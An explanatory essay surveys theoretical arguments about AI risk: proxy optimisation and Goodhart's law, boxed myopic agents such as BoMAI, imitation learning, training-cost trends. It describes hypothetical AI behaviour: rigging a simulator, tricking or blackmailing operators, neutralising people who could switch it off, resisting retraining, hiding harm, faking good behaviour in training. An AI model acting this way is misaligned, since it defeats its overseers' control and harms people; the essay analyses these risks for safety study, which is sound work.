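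Neither extreme describes a real power grid. "The lights stay on and nobody dies" covers an enormous number of possible records, and an agent could probably reach some of them in almost any environment, which favours a small multiplier. But the cluster would also have to exclude every disaster that leaves the lights on, and drawing that boundary may be the hard part of the problem. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. Until someone analyses them, the claim that any safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information remains a conjecture about the real world, because the theorem supporting it describes a much simpler world.

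### Limited capability can be safe and useful

The same model gives a more hopeful result about an agent that cannot, or does not, fully optimise its proxy. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The constrained agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone with no information. It then chooses the mixture that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting mixture

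λ is the optimisation pressure. The agent multiplies each policy's probability in the starting mixture by e^(λ × expected proxy reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When λ is zero, the agent keeps the starting mixture.

Suppose a thousand ways of maintaining the grid software look equally good in advance. Of these, 499 repair faults, with a true value and proxy score of 1. Another 500 change very little, with a true value of 0.8 and a proxy score of 0. The last loosens the safety thresholds and rigs the simulator, with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 3. The table shows what the agent does at different pressures.

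| Pressure λ | Repairs faults | Changes little | Rigs the simulator | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 72.3% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.2% | under 0.1% | 97.8% | 2.96 | 0.02 |

A little optimisation pressure helps because it moves the agent from doing little to repairing faults, but a lot is ruinous because the agent settles on the one policy that exploits the proxy. The proxy score rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong.

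Goldilocks' Law applies to any amount of preference information above zero. As long as some of the starting policies may be better than others, optimising some proxy with no more than that amount of information, at some positive pressure, gives better average performance than the best uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy made by adding random noise to a weak copy of the true reward. Because the noise is unrelated to the true reward, the first slight increase in pressure on average moves probability towards better policies.

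This guarantee establishes only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and a proxy with systematic errors might not behave like one with random noise. The guarantee also covers only the average true value. At λ = 1 that average is higher than at zero, but the chance of rigging the simulator is more than ten times as high. An operator who wants to keep that chance very low would need a true reward that gives a blackout a large negative score, and would then choose a lower pressure.

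Developers already limit optimisation in comparable ways. When they train a language model further with rewards, they often penalise it for moving far from the original model, or they stop training early. Marklund and colleagues describe both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. They also acknowledge that a constrained agent may be less valuable than a capable one with a good objective.

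### Unlimited optimisation and human extinction

Neither part of the March analysis gives the capability level at which danger begins. The main theorem is about a perfect optimiser, and Goldilocks' Law is about some sufficiently gentle one. The table has a turning point between λ = 1 and λ = 2 only because of the numbers chosen for it.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make this gap explicit in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik and his co-authors define a weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", under which pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would end in human extinction. The weak version covers only that extreme limit, whereas a quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause such harm and how that depends on the goal.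 Someone who thinks that no real machine will come close to the limit could accept the weak version and still not expect AI to kill anyone. *Extinction Risks from AI* takes no position on whether even the weak version is true.

One paper sets out what a mathematical model would need before it could test the usual argument that an imperfect goal leads to human extinction. The argument is that people will specify their values imperfectly, an imperfect goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its environment, extreme disruption kills people, and restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent. A suitable model would therefore have to build concepts such as "human" and "harm" out of simpler parts, let the agent take apart almost anything in its environment, and include outcomes that represent extinction. It would also have to give the agent at least one way around its restrictions, such as working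 through other people, copying itself, tampering with a barrier, or using facts about the world that its designers did not know. Finally, experts would have to be able to find the agent's best strategy and prove that it was the best.

The March theorem does not meet this standard. Its outcomes are a list of items with assigned values, and nothing in the mathematics represents a human body or the resources an agent might take from it. The theorem can establish that an objective contains too little information to keep performance above a threshold, but not that the agent would kill everyone. Its definition of catastrophe does not require that.

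Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the features they list would be too complicated to solve. Experiments could replace proofs, but the most informative ones might require building the dangerous agent. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that extinction risk from AI, if real, cannot be detected with current scientific methods.

### Almost perfect objectives with the worst outcome

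In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that agree with human values nearly everywhere. They imagine researchers who deploy an agent only after checking that its values are close to theirs. The agent then optimises the world with steadily increasing power until almost all the probability lies on the states it values most. They call an agent's values fully catastrophic if this process reduces human value to its minimum for every type of optimiser and every starting point.

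In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one train, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1, so with enough power it crashes the trains.

If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong state is enough for a catastrophic proxy, so the required accuracy becomes stricter as the number of possible states grows. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so the researchers would have to guarantee an error rate below about one in a million, which means no errors at all. The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect and the true values take more than two levels. If 99 states out of 10,000 are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all 99 and at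 least one more, so guaranteeing an error rate below 1 per cent would rule it out.

In a continuous world, researchers can't rule out catastrophe by ensuring that the agent's values differ from theirs by more than a small tolerance in only a tiny fraction of cases. However small the tolerance and the fraction, Cross and colleagues can construct a catastrophic proxy by taking human values and adding a spike at the worst state. They can make the spike thin enough to meet the guarantee, and an optimiser with enough power will still find it.

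In the last case, a restaurant agent cares about the number of meals it serves and about customer satisfaction, just as its owners do, but it weighs them differently. With a limited budget, it can serve fewer good meals or more bad ones, and some weightings lead it to give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. So even without a hidden spike, an objective that lists everything people care about can fail if the agent trades those things off at the wrong rate. The agent's choice will still be efficient, meaning that neither quantity nor satisfaction could be improved without making the other worse. How bad that choice can be depends on how little people value the worst efficient option.

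These proofs all show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the spike as unnatural and saying they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the check is strong. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces. An obvious candidate is one that favours simple functions, but the probability it assigns to a function depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

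The March theorem goes further on this point. Because it concerns average performance, it applies to every method of constructing a proxy that transmits too few bits, not only to a deliberately awkward example. However, it assumes that rewards are independent, which Cross and colleagues do not need to assume.

### When a small error does only a little damage

By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes a short proof that the loss from a misspecified objective can be bounded. If the proxy value and the true value of every policy the agent could follow differ by at most ε, an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best available policy.

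For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the best policy has a true value of 0.90. That policy's proxy value is then at least 0.85. The agent chooses the policy with the highest proxy value, which must also be at least 0.85, so the chosen policy's true value is at least 0.80. The loss is at most 0.10, however capable the agent is.

The 2ε bound is consistent with the railway example, in which the proxy was exactly right three times out of four but off by 1 for the crash. With ε = 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. It is informative only when the proxy's error is small in every case, whereas Cross and colleagues allow large errors in rare cases. Those cases matter because a powerful optimiser can find them and steer towards them.

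The bound does not conflict with the information argument either, because a proxy with a small error everywhere contains a great deal of information. Suppose there are a million independent outcomes, each with a one in a hundred chance of being acceptable. Knowing the status of every outcome takes about 81,000 bits, while picking out one acceptable outcome takes about 7. A designer who could keep ε small everywhere would already have supplied most of the information that Marklund and colleagues consider prohibitive to supply.

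Sienicki and Sienicki add that the two values must be on a common scale. A proxy that doubles every true value is numerically wrong almost everywhere, yet it ranks the policies perfectly and causes no loss. They also note that a small loss does not guarantee safety if the "true" value leaves out a critical constraint. For example, if it doesn't account for blackouts, an agent could black out a region and still lose almost nothing by this measure.

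### What real training can guarantee

Ordinary testing cannot show that a proxy's error is small for every policy. Suppose testers check 10,000 random settings of the twenty railway switches and find no mistakes. They can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000, but more than 300 settings could still be wrong. An agent choosing at random would seldom pick one of these, but an optimiser will pick one if the proxy scores it highest. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that a proxy that correlates with the true value in ordinary cases may stop doing so for the unusual policies that optimisation finds.

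It is harder to say whether real training provides enough information in Marklund and colleagues' sense. They claim that their results cover any objective produced by modern industrial methods. In one common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Each choice provides at most one bit, so a million choices provide at most a million bits, less than half of the 2.3 million in the earlier example. But developers often build the reward on top of a language model already trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear. The theorem cannot establish how much of that information ends up in the objective, or whether it concerns the situations that a very capable agent would create.

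The March theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed and that the agent maximises it. Whether trained systems maximise anything is a separate dispute, and Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually deploy models with frozen weights that do not explicitly optimise an objective. The fixed objective is easier to change. People could correct the agent as it works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. On the grid, it could ask the engineers before loosening a safety threshold, so nobody would need to list every forbidden change beforehand. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a promising way to reduce the information needed at the start, but they have not proved that it avoids catastrophe. Kovarik and colleagues warn that an agent receiving constant human feedback may in effect be maximising long-term human approval, which is itself a proxy. If the grid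 agent could win the engineers' approval with a rigged test report, asking their permission would not protect the grid.

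## Goals, training methods and limits that would break the argument

In the theoretical argument, an agent is dangerous only if it keeps seeking a higher score when it already has a good one, cares about results far enough ahead for gaining power to be useful, and can affect the world outside its computer. A designer who reliably removed one of these conditions might not need to describe human preferences in full. Some critics think ordinary training already avoids the danger because it doesn't produce maximisers.

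### Settling for enough

Bostrom describes an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and keeps counting them, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Its designers could change the goal to being at least 99.9 per cent sure that there are 32. Two or three checks would make the agent that sure, and it would then gain nothing from checking again or acquiring more resources.

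But the new goal doesn't rule out the steelworks. A plan that seizes one and counts the clips a billion times also passes the 99.9 per cent threshold, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modest plan. Its behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass. An agent that tries ordinary methods first and stops at the first success will probably just count the clips again. If it instead picks at random, and one passing plan in a million is catastrophic, a thousand copies that each complete a thousand tasks a day would pick a catastrophic plan about once a day.

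The target has to be modest as well. If the designers ask for 99.9999999 per cent, perhaps only plans that guard against burglars, power cuts and interference by engineers will pass. An agent might also find that the easiest way to reach its target is to start another program that maximises without limit.

A short horizon makes power less useful, as in the camera example, because power takes time to gain and its benefits come later. But a deadline protects people only if the agent can't benefit from harming them before the deadline. An agent given one hour to raise an account's balance might break into the bank in that time.

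### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) tries to close this gap by ending the agent's horizon before its actions can affect anything outside its room. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximise only the total reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step gives a reward of 0.

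Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 40 the agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and seize a power station for it. Once the door opened, the agent would get no reward for the remaining 60 steps, and the power station would come too late to affect its reward for the episode. If it answered the operator's questions well instead, it could earn up to 60 more units of reward. The agent therefore has no use for power outside the room, even if it understands the outside world perfectly.

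A problem like the one with the camera remains, because the computer stores the operator's rewards in memory. If the agent believes its true reward is the number in the memory cell, not the number the operator typed, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the cell.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a hypothesis that needs 20 extra units gets about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. If reward depends on what the operator types, the agent only has to track the room during the episode and can update its picture of the outside world afterwards. If outside events can change the current reward, it has to track those events too, which should take more memory.

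Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a hypothesis under which its effects on the outside world cannot change its current reward. They also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. Neither theorem specifies when its result will take hold. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the guarantee and offers only informal reasons to trust the agent before then. The main reason is that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

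The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, which requires far more hypotheses than any real computer could handle. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the dangerous hypotheses need more memory. In support of the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that memory use grew with environment size. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence about an agent that models the whole Earth.

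BoMAI could still mislead its operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers, and correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as dangerous, because people could discover the errors and adjust the method. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but it can act there only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. Doing nothing would also mean not using the agent's answers, which is why people would build it. A convincing but faulty vaccine design could do great harm even if the agent had no ambition.

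### Seizing the reward and then doing nothing

One optimistic conjecture is that a powerful reward-seeker would be harmless, because its objective would be fully met once it controlled its own reward. It might even simplify itself until receiving the reward took almost no energy or thought. The agent in the AIXIjs grid world seems to support this, since it stays on the square that fixes its reward at the maximum.

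But nobody in the grid world can take the square away. Suppose a real agent expects a reward of 1 at each of a million remaining steps, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off immediately. That chance lowers its expected total reward by 10,000, so removing the threat is worthwhile if doing so sacrifices less reward than that. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a reward maximiser to neutralise people who could threaten its reward. The agent could rewrite itself to stop caring about the future, but it would judge the rewrite by its present objective, under which leaving its reward unprotected scores worse.

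The conjecture is more plausible for an agent that gives little weight to the future, or one whose tampering damages its ability to plan. If an agent gains control of its reward while it is still weak, it will probably stop doing useful work, and its operators can notice and repair it. The danger comes from an agent that gains control only once it is strong enough to defend that control. Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic view has been proved.

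### Learning to act like a person

Imitation learning uses no reward. The system learns to predict what a person would do in each situation, and then does it. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they did, so an imitator that seized control and then let humanity die would be a very inaccurate imitation of a person.

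One objection is that nobody knows what people would do with unlimited power, because nobody has had it. Some would surely use it to rule everyone else. The objection matters most if an imitator already has such power. To gain it, the imitator would have to do something that no person in its training data has managed.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a formal safety argument for an imitator that can ask its human demonstrator for help. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the paper places an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. The imitator's requests for help rapidly become rarer. The limit is only useful if the demonstrator is safe, so imitating a reckless person would still be dangerous.

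Cohen and Hutter set out to rebut six arguments that imitation is dangerous. Most such arguments suppose that some part of the imitator takes over the rest. In one, which they trace to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system must sometimes decide what to think about in order to predict accurately. Those decisions serve the goal of accuracy, so the part of the system that makes them could do best by taking control of humanity and devoting all resources to prediction.

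Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main point, though, is that this part of the system would not think its choices could affect the outside world. So far, its choices have only changed the course of a calculation, and the simplest account of their effects ends when the calculation does. To plan a takeover, it would need a more complicated account in which the same choices alter a particular computer on Earth and, through it, other things, even though it would never have seen this happen.

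This is compatible with Cohen's argument that a real-world agent needs little extra complexity to model the device that delivers its reward, because the agents in the two cases have observed different things. A robot has seen its actions move objects and can easily test what happens when it covers the camera, whereas the inner part of a predictor has no such evidence. Cohen and Hutter's reply would be weaker for an imitator that keeps learning while it observes how people react to its outputs.

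The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a stranger argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A good predictor has to consider many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting the data and plan to include a few well-timed errors that would give them influence over our world. If the predictor took this explanation seriously, it might reproduce the errors. But to match the human data, these beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter point out that a hypothesis that picks our world from the same collection, without any beings, is simpler and fits the data just as well.

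David Krueger's argument starts from the idea that perfect pursuit of a goal may be simpler to describe than a person's flawed pursuit of it. A predictor should soon drop that description, because perfect planners would have behaved differently from the people in its data. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system could behave well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. Cohen and Hutter reject both arguments, but evidence from behaviour can't easily settle the second, because such a system would match the training data throughout training.

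A pure imitator may be safe, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect it to become more capable than the people it imitates. The paper proposes using a model that predicts what people might write under other conditions, including people who do not yet exist. That could produce more advanced work, but still only work that some conceivable human could do.

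The leading language models are no longer pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model. The penalty resembles the distance penalty in Goldilocks' Law. The paper shows that it does not reliably control an advanced agent when the predictive model gives weight to many hypotheses about what a trusted person would do. Suppose the predictive model gives a strange plan a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that always follows that plan differs from the model by only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), however harmful the plan is. If the extra reward exceeds the penalty for 10 bits, the agent will follow the plan.

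### Whether training produces a maximiser

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies Hutter's model, believes that agents which keep learning from reward over long horizons will approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it acknowledges that the claim needs more rigorous support. A commenter on its announcement accepts that theorists can define a series of agents with this property but sees little reason to think real agents will follow that series. Developers usually train a model on a large body of existing data and then apply rewards over limited episodes, through a fairly secure channel, because the rewards have to communicate what the developers want. The commenter expects them to widen the scope of training only if the rewards still communicate this.

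Another argument against single-minded maximisers is evolutionary. Training works by trial and error, and it tends to find strategies that beat similar ones, which need not be the best of all. For example, a system that runs a port's cranes might earn reward for each container it loads onto a ship. Skipping a few inspections raises its score, and nobody may notice. Disabling the safety barriers raises it further until a crane kills somebody, and then the operators shut down and discard the system. More deaths would bring a stronger response. Total takeover might earn the highest score, but trial and error would have to pass through many strategies that end in deletion before reaching it.

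A maximiser is also at a disadvantage when its operators want to change its task. A system that maximises the number of containers on ships has to resist being retrained to load trains, however poor its chances of success. A more flexible system accepts the retraining and stays in use.

This argument depends on AI improving gradually, world takeover being difficult, and people seeing the harm. Training removes strategies that get caught, so undetected cheating can survive, and a system that understands its operators might learn to hide harm instead of avoiding it. A system that plans can compare plans it has never tried, so it doesn't have to reach takeover by small steps. Training favours harmful strategies if a government trains a system for unrestricted war, or if a company ignores crimes that raise its profits.

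Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also deny that training produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, but they think this increases the danger. The system falls short if the network is too small to represent the best solution, if the training data differ from the real world, or if the training procedure stops before it finds the best settings available. For example, a network that learns to recognise insects from ordinary photographs may rely on leaves in the background and fail when an insect sits on a plate.

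The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants, so whether further optimisation helps depends on how extreme the proxy's errors are compared with the differences in true value. Suppose the true values of a million candidate systems follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each system's score equals its true value, except that one system in a thousand exploits a flaw that adds 20. The highest-scoring tenth have an average true value of about 1.7, but the highest-scoring thousandth all exploit the flaw and average about 0. If the flaw added only 0.1, stricter selection would keep raising the average true value.

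Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal. They therefore want to limit optimisation, which developers could do by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. But they assume instrumental convergence when they argue that a misdirected system would escape control. Errors in training could also leave a system without a stable goal, and therefore without a steady reason to seek power.

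### Steady error or incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the errors of capable models are. They divide error into bias, which is consistent error, and variance, which is error that changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

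The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

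Across these tasks, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had substantially less coherent errors, though their accuracy was similar.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (learned numbers), the errors of larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

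Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the real world can seldom use this method, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against treating the models they tested as smaller versions of AIXI. It is weaker evidence about arbitrary objectives, because they chose tasks with clear targets and believe the training objectives suited those tasks. They warn that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Their measure also compares separate attempts, so a model that skilfully pursued a harmful goal in one attempt out of 30 could still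 be measured as incoherent. The frontier models in the study all date from 2025.

Different AI designs may also fail in different ways. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the apparent niceness of present language models is probably not a front for scheming, especially in models that came before heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also argues that the general argument for expecting scheming is sound, but applies to other kinds of AI, such as systems built around reinforcement learning and an explicit model of the world.

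### Who has to adopt a safe design

All these safeguards protect people only from systems that have them, and they have drawbacks for their users. BoMAI can't work outside its room, a pure imitator may be no better than the people it copies, and a developer who limits optimisation may give up performance. A company that wants an agent to run a business for a year has reasons to choose a riskier design. The more developers there are, the harder it is to persuade all of them to accept these drawbacks. In reply to comments on the AIXI Labs announcement, a member of the organisation suggested that human coordination may now be a bigger obstacle than the technical problem. With coordination, people could pause AI development or deploy only safe systems.

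A safe agent would not necessarily protect people from someone else's dangerous one. If BoMAI worked out that a rival's agent was about to seize a power grid, its only reward for helping to prevent this would be whatever the operator gave it for a useful warning during the episode. The operator could ask for advice on defence, but people outside the room would still have to carry it out.

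## How quickly the means to build capable AI become cheap and public

The more people who can build dangerous AI, the more developers would have to adopt a safe design. In 2020 Bergal worried that a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to build safe general AI. Two of her conditions for this were that know-how limits progress more than computing power does and that organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

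She doubted that AI companies could keep their work secret, because well-funded attackers could steal their software or extort information from their researchers. The companies also disclose a lot themselves, because the field expects researchers to publish and secretive employers find it harder to recruit them. It seemed to her that people who study AI risk thought more about races between a few large organisations than about a world with many AI builders.

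### Whether a few builders come first

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Bergal that such a world is unlikely, because at first only a couple of groups would be able to build general AI, and one of them probably would. He expected things to get much better or much worse very quickly after that, which would leave little time for the many later builders to matter.

He allowed for two exceptions. One is a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers are already widespread when somebody discovers the missing method. If the method then leaks, many groups can use it at once. The other is a ban on the research that fails after some years, when many groups might already have the computers and background knowledge they need.

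Another commenter doubted that the first system would be so decisive. In their example, one system costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker ones cost $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones cost $10,000 each. Each tier costs $10 billion in total, so the weaker systems together could be more powerful than the best one. But the example assumes that every copy is expensive. If development is expensive but extra copies are cheap, the owner of the best system can run many copies of it. Current AI models are closer to this case.

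Kokotajlo's reply therefore depends on how much the first system can do before others catch up. He thought the possibility that it might do too little was plausible enough to consider. In Bergal's variant, for example, safe AI comes first but cannot protect people from unsafe AI built soon afterwards.

### A method that needs little computing power

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes an extreme case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't believe that large language models will reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train it from scratch to human level. Once researchers had developed the method, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could probably use it to train a superintelligence.

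Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He regards the cortex, its outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, and he points out that a small genome holds the instructions for building a brain. People with this same brain design invented farming and rockets, which had little to do with survival on the African savannah. So a powerful general learner with a fairly short description exists, and nobody yet knows how it works.

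He also thinks that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, would separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence, whereas he reads the forecast scenario *AI 2027* as implying millions of person-years. His case is partly an answer to Bergal and partly a version of Kokotajlo's reply, because the ability to build the system would be very widespread, but the first group to finish might create something powerful enough to take over before the others had started.

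One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found the method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, which could have been added much earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show only that a simple idea can remain undiscovered. The brain is better evidence that such a method exists, but it doesn't establish how much arithmetic a computer would need to match it. For that, Byrnes relies on his own views about what the brain computes. He thinks such AI is "probably 5–25 years" away but adds that nobody really knows.

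Data on language models can't test this guess. They can test Bergal's more ordinary concern that today's methods will become cheap.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Researchers track how quickly capable AI gets cheaper to build by measuring algorithmic efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls differ widely. Bengio and colleagues report a factor of 2 to 6 each year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

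*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability scale. With computing power held fixed, better algorithms raised capability by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying computing power by e, about 2.7, raised it by 0.168 units. A year of better algorithms therefore had the same effect as 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, or about 6 times the computing power (e^1.77 ≈ 6). Among the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, the central estimate was a factor of 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

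The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each capability level, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to get a rate of decline. The median rate across levels was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's own judgement was 60, which means that the required computation halved about every two months.

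The author expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The older estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. MIRI's figures include the later stages. They may also be too high, because developers tune newer models to the tests and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also often reason for longer before they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to running.

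The choice of estimate changes the timeline by years. If training a capability costs $100 million today, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach $100,000, which a small business or a criminal group could raise. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log(1,000)/log(r) years. The last column of the table adds the effect of better hardware, which according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026) has increased the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades.

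| Yearly fall in required computation | Years to reach $100,000 from efficiency alone | Years with better hardware as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 16× | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The times in the table may be too short, because they assume that training costs fall at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. The work by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but for runs of about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, the gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade. A modern AI chip performs 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute, so a $100,000 run would be vastly larger, and its gains should be larger too. But shrinking a run a thousandfold still moves it towards sizes where better algorithms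 help less.

The gains also came unevenly. At 2023 computing levels, 72 per cent of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind present language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Costs might therefore change slowly for several years and then drop sharply when someone publishes a new design.

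OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. According to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as many. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error.

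If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Kimi's training took about 4 million chip-hours and cost $8 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that. Many companies but very few individuals could afford such a run.

### Why the newest models stay expensive

The newest models stay expensive even as last year's capabilities become cheaper to train, because developers spend the savings on better models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computation as the largest ones use now. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that training computation grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, mostly because investment in computing hardware rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

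For example, a company that spends $100 million on a training run now and raises its budget 2.5-fold each year will spend about $1.6 billion on a run three years from now. By then, with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a follower could reproduce the original model for about $460,000. The newest model would cost more than 3,000 times as much as the copy.

So Bergal's condition that know-how should matter more than computing power is false for anyone who wants to build the world's best system, but increasingly true for anyone content to be a few years behind. How much protection that delay gives depends on the kind of danger. A model that can guide someone through making a pandemic virus is dangerous however good the newest models are. But if a model has to outwit defenders to do harm, they may be able to keep it in check with better models of their own.

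### The wait for a free copy

People can download an open-weight model instead of training their own. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching. An earlier analysis, for January 2023 to October 2025, had put the average at three months, so the gap has recently widened a little.

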